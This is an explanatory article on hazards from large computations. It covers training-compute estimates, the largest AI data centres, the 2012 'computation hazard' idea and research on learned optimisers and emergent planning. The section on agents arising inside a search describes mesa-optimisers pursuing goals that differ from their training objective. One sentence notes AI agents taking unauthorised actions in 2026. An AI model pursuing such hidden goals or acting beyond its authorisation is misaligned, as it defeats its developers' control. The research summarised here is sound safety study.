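# Hazards from Large-Scale Computation

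## How large computations are measured and who runs them

Hazards from large-scale computation are the ways a very large computing project might cause serious harm, up to a catastrophe for humanity. The subject began as speculation about computers far larger than any then running. Companies have since built several single sites for artificial intelligence (AI), each with the computing power of half a million or more top-end chips. The central dispute is whether the danger comes from size itself or from what people do with the computing power.

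### Units and a worked example

People in the field use "compute" as a noun for computing resources, meaning the chips and the operations they carry out. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of work, whereas FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Writers confuse the two often enough that it is worth checking which one they mean.

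An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on internal numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A computation called a training run, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time. For a language model, the first stage of training adjusts the weights to better predict the next word in a vast store of text. A later stage often uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries actions, such as writing a piece of code, and the training process makes the ones that score well more likely. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. One answer takes far less computation than the training run, but a popular service produces a great many answers. Training and inference both run on clusters, which are large sets of chips linked to work on one computation.

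Chips differ in speed, so a bare count of them tells little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, counts in H100-equivalents instead: it divides each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse and fast kind, at which Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second. In the more precise 16-bit arithmetic the chip manages about half that, which gives the round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s that people use for quick sums. (10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.)

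The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak they really achieve, times the length of the run in seconds. Engineers call the share "utilisation", and it stays well below 100% because chips sit idle while data arrive from memory or from other chips. Take 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

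100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Laws that attach duties to training above a set number of FLOP depend on this calculation, but an outsider can check only part of it. A satellite photograph shows roughly how many chips a building holds, but not whether the run lasted 60 days or 120, or whether utilisation was 25% or 45%. Those two unknowns can change the result by a factor of three or more.

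A second way to estimate training computation uses the size of the model and the amount of training text rather than details of the machines. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment of text, so a model with 500 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This method works only if the developer publishes both numbers, and most leading developers don't.

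### The largest training runs

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that the company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known in mid-2026. Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP.

These are all estimates, and some are much better than others. Epoch AI grades each figure in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 for Doubao-pro, a Chinese model, is "high-precision" because the sizes of the model and its dataset are known. The estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, is "low-precision" because it is based on a remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The true value could be anywhere between 1.1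 × 10^25 and 10^26. The estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4 is "speculative", a guess based on the likely size of related models.

For most closed models of 2026, whose weights the developer keeps private, nobody has published even a speculative estimate of training compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, notes that exact training compute is often proprietary. So a record that has stood since July 2025 is weak evidence that runs have stopped growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that trend from Grok 4 gives about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a run one year later,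 but no one outside the companies can say whether such a run has happened.

The hardware for it exists. The largest known AI site by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI's name since the rocket company SpaceX bought it). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With the same 40% and 100 days, the formula above gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the Grok 4 estimate. A run the size of Grok 4 would take the whole site about ten days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, made a similar calculation for the largest site of December 2025 and found that it could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, more than twenty times a month.

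Such calculations assume that one training run uses the whole data centre, which may never happen. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic, and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. A data centre's capacity limits the size of the cluster inside it, but a training run can exceed that limit if engineers link several campuses into one cluster. This is still uncommon, and engineers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale.

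### Sites and growth

Ranked by electricity, the order of the sites changes. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives these figures for November 2026:

- New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic: about 1,037 megawatts (MW)
- Colossus 2: about 946 MW
- Stargate Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses: about 824 MW

The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 ranks second in electrical power but first in computing power because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. The figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other losses add about a fifth for companies like Amazon, so New Carlisle could draw over 1,200 MW at its peak. The figures also describe capacity, and a site draws less on a quiet day. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263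 MW in 2028.

Epoch AI's researchers derive such numbers from building permits, company statements and satellite pictures they buy. When they find nothing better, they infer the power of the computers from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or in the yard. They reckon that four in five of their estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

The growth rates are easier to compare side by side:

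| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest single site | about 2.3× | 10 months | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |
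| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

The estimated growth rate of the largest site's computing power is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to simulate measurement error, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. Epoch AI also expects no site to have much more computing power than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

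The growth rates in the first and third rows of the table cannot stay this far apart indefinitely. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows two and a half times, each record run has to use a larger share of the world's chips or last longer than the one before. There is room for that at present, since Colossus 2 amounts to roughly 7% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold through 2025. Epoch AI thinks the present trends look set to continue through 2030, but extending the fivefold trend much further assumes either that the supply of chips will grow faster or that training runs will use most of it.

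Raw operations per second are also an incomplete measure of capacity, because inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run models on long, multi-step tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The number of AI systems that can run at once may therefore be rising faster than the table suggests.

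### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Governments and universities used to own most of the large machines. In Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of its stock is chips it designed itself.

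Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The owner can even be a competitor. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a site that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. When a model trains on rented machines, the user decides what runs but the owner could cut the power, so both may control the computation.

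Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone accounting for 10% to 15%. Much of the rest is used by cloud customers or in ordinary products, such as the systems that choose which advertisements to show.

Computing power is just as concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes for itself. These shares are by location, but a Chinese company can rent machines abroad and an American one can build in the Gulf. Smuggling also makes the figures less certain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports,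 a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Even so, the difference between the two countries' top sites is large. The Chinese company Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The same institute's map of data centres, the most detailed public one, covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Much of the rest is presumably in smaller buildings that are harder to spot.

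### Why the subject is now mostly about AI

Large computations existed long before language models. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States does not have to test them. It runs at about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower and far more exact than the arithmetic AI uses. It draws about 30 MW. A full year at that speed is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, around a ninth of the Grok 4 estimate, and many separate projects share the time. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead because El Capitan's arithmetic is more precise. El Capitan has about 44,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 in 8-bit work, so Colossus 2 is still more than thirty times its size by that measure.

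Cryptocurrency mining comes closer to AI in electricity use. The Bitcoin network probably draws between 10 and 20 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. But mining can't be measured in FLOP, because miners' chips can only make guesses at a numerical puzzle. The network makes something like 10^21 guesses a second, and no guess builds on the one before.

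A tenfold increase in compute also has different effects in different cases. A weather simulation becomes more detailed. Bitcoin produces coins at the same pace as before, because its software makes the puzzle harder as computing power grows. An AI training run has tended to yield a model with abilities its predecessor lacked, which nobody programmed into it and nobody could exactly predict. Most present discussion of dangerous computation concerns AI because of these new abilities, more than because of the power it consumes, though some of the older worries apply equally to simulations.

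### Four ways to do harm

A large computation might do harm while it runs, for example if a program with its own aims or a simulated being that can suffer arises inside it. Its output might be harmful, such as a model that can design a weapon. The people who control it might use it against others. The facility might also physically damage its surroundings, for example when a load as large as a city's disconnects from the power grid within seconds.

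## What a computation hazard is

The term "computation hazard" dates from 2012. *Computation Hazards* (Altair, 2012), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, defined it as "a large negative consequence that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation". Its main example is a program that has to predict what people will do. The program models them so accurately that the simulated people are conscious and can suffer, and it destroys them by the million once it no longer needs them. Nobody in the example intends this harm, and it happens before anyone reads the output.

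Altair presented the post as a summary of existing ideas. He thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, Daniel Dewey, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead, who were discussing the risks of advanced AI at the time. He credited the idea of simulated people to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, and a commenter traced it further back, to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

The idea also had an older name, "metacomputational hazard", where "meta" refers to computations that work by running other computations. In spring 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, used the term in two posts. One classified question-answering AIs and was based on an old draft of Dewey's, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The other, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), listed open questions, including how much to worry about such hazards. He gave three examples: the problem of testing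 whether a program is a person, self-fulfilling predictions, and "acausal hijacking", in which a program changes its behaviour because it has reasoned about a mind it has no contact with.

### Three wordings

Later writers loosened the definition. *Computation Hazard*, an October 2012 wiki entry by the LessWrong user joaolkf, at first kept Altair's word "merely" and described the risk as inherent in any vast amount of computation. An edit then removed "merely" and added "complex". The entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, now refers to "vast amounts of complex computation" and describes the risk only as more likely in such computations. On the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Leo and Pablo (2020) defined a computation hazard more broadly still, as "a risk arising from great computational power".

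These definitions cover different things. If a company used its data centres to rig an election, that would be a risk arising from great computational power, but not a computation hazard in Altair's sense, because the harm would come from the managers' decision. The definition that uses "complex" is hard to dispute, since almost anyone would accept that big, complicated computations sometimes go wrong. Altair's is the most useful of the three because it includes a claim that could be false, that the amount of computation can be enough by itself to create a hazard.

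### The general argument

Altair argued for that claim in three steps:

1. A large computation will probably consist of running many diverse algorithms.
2. Many algorithms are computation hazards.
3. So, all else equal, the larger the computation, the more likely it is to produce a hazard.

Suppose a computation runs N different programs, and each has an independent chance p of being hazardous. The chance that at least one is hazardous is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when that product is small. If p is one in a trillion, running a million programs gives a one-in-a-million chance that at least one is hazardous, while running a trillion gives a chance of about 63%. The argument is sound under these assumptions, but the size of the risk depends entirely on N and p.

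N is the number of different programs, which can be small even when the number of operations is large. The Bitcoin network makes every guess with the same algorithm, so N is still 1 after a decade of mining.

The problem with p is the word "many". If one hazardous program exists, then infinitely many do, because anyone can add a useless line to it and get another. We can't infer from this what fraction of programs are hazardous, which is what matters. Altair himself acknowledged that most algorithms may be morally neutral and that a very short program couldn't be a hazard on a normal computer.

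He therefore described two ways a computation might reach a hazard. On the exhaustive route, it runs nearly all programs, including the dangerous ones. His model for this was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that tests every possible hypothesis. On the selective route, it runs far fewer programs but is especially likely to pick hazardous ones. His examples of this were agents, which choose actions by their expected effect on a goal; predictors, which take in data and forecast what comes next; and oracles, which only answer questions. He gave predictors and oracles particular attention because people often consider them safer.

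### How far an exhaustive search gets

A program is a string of bits, and there are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of programs to run. Take a computer with a budget of 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. It runs every possible program, shortest first, and stops each one after a million steps:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^6 steps per program = 10^24 programs

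Programs of up to 78 bits: about 6.0 × 10^23

Programs of up to 79 bits: about 1.2 × 10^24

The budget runs out about two thirds of the way through the 79-bit programs. A byte stores one letter of English text, so the longest programs tested, at just under ten bytes, are about as long as the word "hypothesis".

A bigger computer barely increases the length of the programs that can all be run through. Ten times the computation adds 3.3 bits. If computation grew fivefold a year, as the compute in training runs has, adding a single byte would take about three and a half years. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes an estimate that a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics could perform 10^51 operations a second. Such a computer with the mass of the Sun, running for ten billion years, would get through all programs of up to about 308 bits, or 39 letters.

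On an ordinary processor, ten bytes hold perhaps three or four instructions, enough to add up a column of numbers or fill the memory with a repeating pattern, but too few to store a description of a brain. What a short program can do depends somewhat on the programming language. If a language had a built-in command for simulating a human being, a one-byte program could do it. But in that case the language's designer would have created the hazard, and the search would only have found the command.

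Short programs can nevertheless do complicated things if they run for long enough. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Its rule fits into 18 bits, and enthusiasts have built working computers out of its patterns. In the busy beaver game, covered in gwern.net's *‘computability’ directory*, mathematicians look for the small programs that run longest before stopping. The programs are Turing machines, idealised computers with a tape and a few internal states. Among five-state machines that eventually stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. One six-state machine runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. Specifying a six-state machine takes only about 58 bits, so the search described above would include this one, but would cut it off after a million steps,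 long before it stopped.

Nobody can rule out a hazardous ten-byte program just because it is short. If the universe follows from brief laws and a simple starting state, then the run of some short program would contain every person who has ever lived. But a million steps would allow very little thought. At 10^15 operations a second, a common rough figure for the human brain, they amount to a billionth of a second. If the computer gave each program 10^15 steps instead, enough for one second, the budget of 10^30 would cover only the programs up to about 49 bits. A short program that grew a mind from a simple start would need still more steps, because it would first have to run through everything that came before the mind.

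Altair saw that running most algorithms was infeasible and suggested that running a large random sample of them might be enough to pose a hazard. Sampling allows longer programs, but it doesn't improve the odds of finding a dangerous one. If a hazard requires 1,000 particular bits, a random program will have them about once in 10^301 attempts. A random sample is dangerous only if dangerous programs are fairly common, and nobody has given a reason to think they are.

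### The objections and what Altair conceded

The first long comment under Altair's post made much the same point without the arithmetic. The commenter couldn't imagine a hazard from a computer that runs most algorithms, even if someone turned the whole solar system into computing hardware and used all the Sun's energy. Altair replied that this was hard to estimate because he didn't know how many operations the solar system could supply or how small a program could be and still matter morally. The calculation for a Sun-sized computer largely answers the first question. The second is still open, though only a very unusual theory of moral status would count a 39-letter program run for a million steps as a person.

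Altair and the commenter then disagreed about the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given size can run before stopping. Altair pointed out, correctly, that this has nothing to do with whether the program contains a person. The commenter answered that it greatly affects how much computation a search takes. If an accidental hazard exists at all, the commenter thought, it is probably a small program that runs for an extremely long time, like a Game of Life that continues until the board is empty. Practical approximations to an exhaustive search save computation by skipping those programs. This seems right, and it leaves little chance of encountering a hazard this way, because a full search never gets far enough and an approximation skips the programs most likely to contain one. Altair agreed that the category was "not realistic" and said he had included it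 mostly for philosophical interest and completeness.

The same commenter objected that hazards from simulation and hazards from agents have little in common. A simulated person can suffer even if the computer is sealed in a vault and nobody looks at the output. To harm the outside world, an agent with a bad goal needs some way to affect it, such as a network connection or a person who follows its advice. Cutting the network cable might therefore help against an agent, but it wouldn't help a simulated person who is suffering.

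Another commenter could think only of hazards that involve simulated people and asked for others. Altair listed four: agents that improve themselves, powerful agents inside a simulation, self-fulfilling prophecies, and oracles or predictors that turn into agents. The commenter replied that in such cases the damage comes from the actions that the computation helps a system choose, not from the computation itself. This is a serious problem for Altair's definition, which contains the word "merely". Of the hazards he collected, only the suffering of simulated people clearly fits the definition.

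Altair ended the post by asking whether "computation hazard" was a valid concept, distinct from other risks of AI. In the comments he admitted to worrying that it "doesn't carve reality at its joints", meaning that it groups things that don't belong together. He was probably right, because simulated suffering and runaway agents may both be real dangers, but they share little apart from needing a large computer, and an argument that one is dangerous doesn't show that the other is.

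### Quantity or content: four cases

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly applies the same physical equations to each one. Halving the size of the boxes in every direction gives eight times as many boxes and requires time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. The extra work makes the forecast sharper but doesn't add a new kind of program, and a model a million times larger would still simulate only air and water. The computation is vast, and complex by any ordinary standard, so it is a counterexample to any claim that size and complexity suffice to make a computation hazardous. That would change if the forecasters added detailed models of the people living in the forecast area, but the danger would then come from the modeled people.

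**A brute-force game search.** Altair imagined someone testing a supercomputer by having it try every possible strategy in a game such as chess or Go. If the rules are Turing complete, meaning players could arrange the pieces to carry out any computation, the search would eventually simulate every algorithm. He called Turing completeness surprisingly easy to achieve, and a 2021 paper by Wynter on Turing completeness in *Civilization*, a commercial strategy game, gives some support to this.

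The commenter who had attacked the exhaustive route replied that such proofs assume infinite or very large boards, and that any machine one could build on a standard board is trivial. A standard Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so a position holds at most 572 bits, or about 72 bytes, which is far too little to encode a person. On a board large enough to encode one, there would be so many positions that the search would never reach those that do. The quantity of computation would therefore matter in principle in this example, but only at a scale that no computer will reach.

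An **evolutionary search** generates random candidates, scores them, keeps the best, makes small random changes to those and scores them again. Using the scores to choose which candidates to keep makes it far faster than blind guessing. For a target of 1,000 bits, blind guessing needs about 10^301 attempts, while a search that flips one bit at a time and keeps every change that brings it closer will typically finish in about 7,000. Altair put evolutionary search on the exhaustive route because the program has no information about what it is running until the scores come in, but that is true only of how it generates candidates, not of how it selects them.

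The toy example assumes a score that rewards partial progress, which many real problems lack. Still, it shows how a guided search can find long, intricate programs that enumeration would never reach. Natural selection, for example, produced creatures that suffer and pursue goals. The amount of computation matters here because more rounds of selection allow more elaborate results, but the scoring rule determines what those results will be. A search that rewards programs for sorting lists quickly is much less likely to cause trouble than one that rewards them for surviving among competitors.

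**A language-model training run.** A training run goes through few algorithms if we count them the way Altair's argument requires. It repeats one procedure, a small adjustment of the weights, perhaps a million times, so it produces at most a million versions of the model, each very similar to the one before. By comparison, an exhaustive search with a budget of 10^30 operations tests 10^24 programs.

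But a training run can produce a string of 8 trillion bits, the size of a model with 500 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. If the run is the size of the earlier worked example, it uses about a thirty-thousandth of the computation that the exhaustive search used to reach 79 bits. Training gets this far because each adjustment changes the weights in a direction that reduces the error, and it tests almost none of the alternatives.

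More computation makes a difference, but a model's capabilities also depend on the text it learns from and on what the developer rewards. After the first stage of training, a language model is a predictor in Altair's sense, and he gave trained neural networks as an example. Later training by trial and reward makes it more like an agent. Some researchers also worry that training could unintentionally produce a learned optimiser, a program that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own.

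### Limiting the size

Altair's first suggestion for avoiding computation hazards was to limit the size or complexity of computations. He acknowledged that this would generally also keep programs below general intelligence, but he thought it a good step while people worked on something better. The Alignment Forum entry similarly recommends keeping computations small and simple until there is some clear reassurance that they are safe.

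Keeping computations small required no sacrifice in 2012, because Altair considered every existing AI system too simple to be a hazard. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks later that year, took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, about a billionth of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer who keeps computations small today gives up the most capable models.

Limiting the size of a computation is also different from limiting its complexity. The Game of Life has a very simple rule and can run indefinitely, while a trained model is a very long program that can answer a question in a second or two. A cap on total operations would restrict both evolutionary searches and training runs, where fewer operations usually produce a less capable result. The same cap would make a weather service's forecasts worse without preventing any harm. Whoever enforces a limit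 therefore needs to know what a computer is running as well as how much computation it performs.

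## Agents that arise unasked inside a search

A developer can know which training procedure a cluster is running without knowing what kind of program it will produce. The procedure scores a program's outputs and keeps the changes that raise the score, whatever goes on inside the program. If searching for ways to reach a goal scores well, training may produce a program that searches this way, even though nobody wrote the search or chose the goal. Altair considered agents the clearest danger in a large computation. An agent that can improve itself forms a feedback loop, like a nuclear reaction, and in *Computation Hazards* he found it difficult to say how far anyone could safely let one run.

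### Learned optimisers

The usual starting point is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a program that searches through possibilities, such as plans or moves, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the program. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Most networks that label photographs probably aren't optimisers either. Training has shaped them to make few errors, but they don't search for ways to make fewer.

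A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is an optimiser that another optimiser has found. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below" and is used as the opposite of "meta". In a training run, the outer optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and its objective is the score the developers picked. The learned optimiser's objective is whatever happened to produce good scores. The learned optimiser is the network itself, which carries out its own search, not a small agent hidden somewhere inside it.

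Suppose a developer rewards a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red boxes, the program that looks for red things would still navigate skillfully, but it would pursue the wrong goal and go to the boxes.

### What favours a learned optimiser

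One condition that Hubinger and colleagues expect to favour a learned optimiser is a varied task. Their argument for this has a simple mathematical form. Say the training procedure has P units of selection to spend, where one unit halves the number of candidate programs. It can spend them on ready-made responses to each of N kinds of situation, or on building a general search into the program. A search that contributes x units in every situation costs f(x) units to build. The total for any one situation is then:

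(P − f(x)) / N + x

The procedure must divide its tuning among N situations, while the search works at full strength in each. Suppose, for illustration, that x units of search use up f(x) = x² of the P = 1,000 units available for tuning. With one situation, the best x is 0.5, which is practically no search. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, and each situation gets 55 units in total, compared with 50 from tuning alone. With 100 situations, it is best to put all 1,000 units into search, which gives each situation about 32 units instead of 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable, including the one that every situation needs a completely different response.

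Pressure to keep programs short also favors search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more room than a general method for solving mazes, so a procedure that selects for short programs might produce a maze-solver even if it trained on only that one maze. Pressure to keep programs fast works against search, because looking up a stored response is quicker. Memory favors search, since a program that can save intermediate results has time for a longer search. Developers can also reduce the need for a learned search by writing one into the system, as they did for the best chess and Go programs of the time.

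Training data about people may also give rise to agents. People pursue goals, so a program that predicts them has to model goal-seeking and might use the same machinery to pursue goals of its own. A pure predictor might also simulate agents, which is a separate hazard. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the related point that training on next-word prediction could produce a learned optimiser, just as reinforcement learning could.

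Even so, training may not be able to produce a program that searches. Most training improves a program in small steps, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. If every path to a working search passes through programs that perform worse, training may never find one.

### The example of natural selection

Hubinger and colleagues' main example is the human brain. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, do this with fixed responses. Humans make plans, but mostly to get food, company and comfort. Pursuing these used to go together with having descendants, but often doesn't now that contraception exists. Caring about these substitutes also takes less thought. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

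The paper offers the analogy with evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen, though a footnote says it isn't expected to survive intense scrutiny. One difference the paper discusses is that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and this favours compact solutions such as a general ability to search. Training sets a network's weights directly, so that pressure is missing. Another difference is that early humans had no way to discover genes, so they couldn't have aimed at spreading them without an inborn theory of heredity, whereas a language model reads a great deal about what its developers want. But knowing about an objective doesn't mean adopting it. People have understood natural selection for over a century and still use contraception.

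*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for relying on the evolution analogy instead of a theory that data could refute. The complaint is reasonable, because a single case can show that a search sometimes produces a planner with different goals, but not how often.

### Programs that copy themselves

Researchers have measured how often programs that copy themselves, which are simpler than agents, appear unasked. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the biologist Thomas Ray started his artificial world Tierra with a hand-written self-copier, and John Koza later found that random search could produce one.

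In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, and most other byte values do nothing. In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for up to 8,192 steps and split it back into two programs. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and there was no scoring rule. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

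Only 3 of 1,000 shorter runs, each lasting 128 rounds, ended in a takeover, so few of these self-copying programs were present from the start. Turning off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

Two of the same researchers have since helped to revise that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a single self-copier without waiting for it to take over. They then compared the soup with programs drawn at random:

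| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction is about six times better than naive guessing at producing a self-copier, but guessing with a better mix of bytes easily outperforms interaction. Interaction mainly helps by letting a self-copier spread once it exists.

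The random-sampling success rate of one in 29 million corresponds to getting about 25 bits right, so a search can find a self-copier after trying only a minute fraction of all 64-byte programs. Success depends heavily on the language. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte self-copier, almost every soup changed over within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes, and none appeared in billions of executions. A variant that needed only 25 bytes also produced none. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, random guessing would need about 10^60 attempts.

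A self-copier isn't an agent, because it doesn't represent copying as a goal or compare ways of doing it. Programs that copy themselves are just the ones that remain. Life on Earth presumably began with something similar and eventually produced planners, so a soup of programs might in principle do the same. But planners took billions of years to evolve, and these experiments produced nothing close to one.

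### Planning in a puzzle game

Better evidence for learned optimisers comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to play it, without giving the network a model of the game or a planning method. The network played as though it planned ahead, but good play could also have come from many learned habits.

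Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. They trained probes, simple formulas for reading information out of a network's internal activity, to predict where the player would walk and where it would push boxes. The probes showed that the network built routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and revised routes that led nowhere.

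A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They changed the network's internal activity to favour the long route. The player took the long walking route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. It pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked about a third of the time or less.

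It is less certain how much the network searches. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the player sometimes walked in circles before a risky push, apparently to gain time, since its plan changed 60% faster while it circled. But they found no sign that it compared several complete plans by their value, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't.

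A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 held planned routes. In the simplest cases, each of these channels represented one direction of movement. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by about 58%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by about 11%. The network extends each route a few squares at a time and sends a negative signal back along routes that hit an obstacle. When routes compete, the strongest suppresses the others.

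Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this settles whether learned optimisers that act as agents exist. Whether it does depends on how strictly one reads the definition, because the network's "objective" is a pattern of signal strengths and not a separate formula for scoring plans. This objective differs slightly from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, but the route signals don't depend on length, and the network usually picks a short route only because short routes connect first. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths. Still, the network has no goal beyond the one its developers trained it for, which is to get boxes onto targets.

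### Language models

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network of Leela, a strong chess program, takes future moves into account when it chooses the current one. Language models are harder to study because they produce text one fragment at a time and have no board on which researchers can look for a plan.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information about later words that a probe can detect from information that changes what the model writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that most earlier studies found only the detectable kind. It names one exception, a 2025 study of rhyming couplets by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who found a representation of the rhyming word before the model had written the line leading up to it. Changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words before it. *Latent Planning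 Emerges with Scale* makes these two effects its standard for planning and, as its title indicates, links the ability to model size.

Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is much more limited than having aims in the world. Modern AI agents appear to reason about how to complete a task, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether these agents optimise a goal internally. A learned optimiser is defined by what happens inside it, so behaviour alone can't settle the question, whether the system is solving a puzzle or taking unauthorised actions, as AI agents did in 2026.

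### Counting the possible goals

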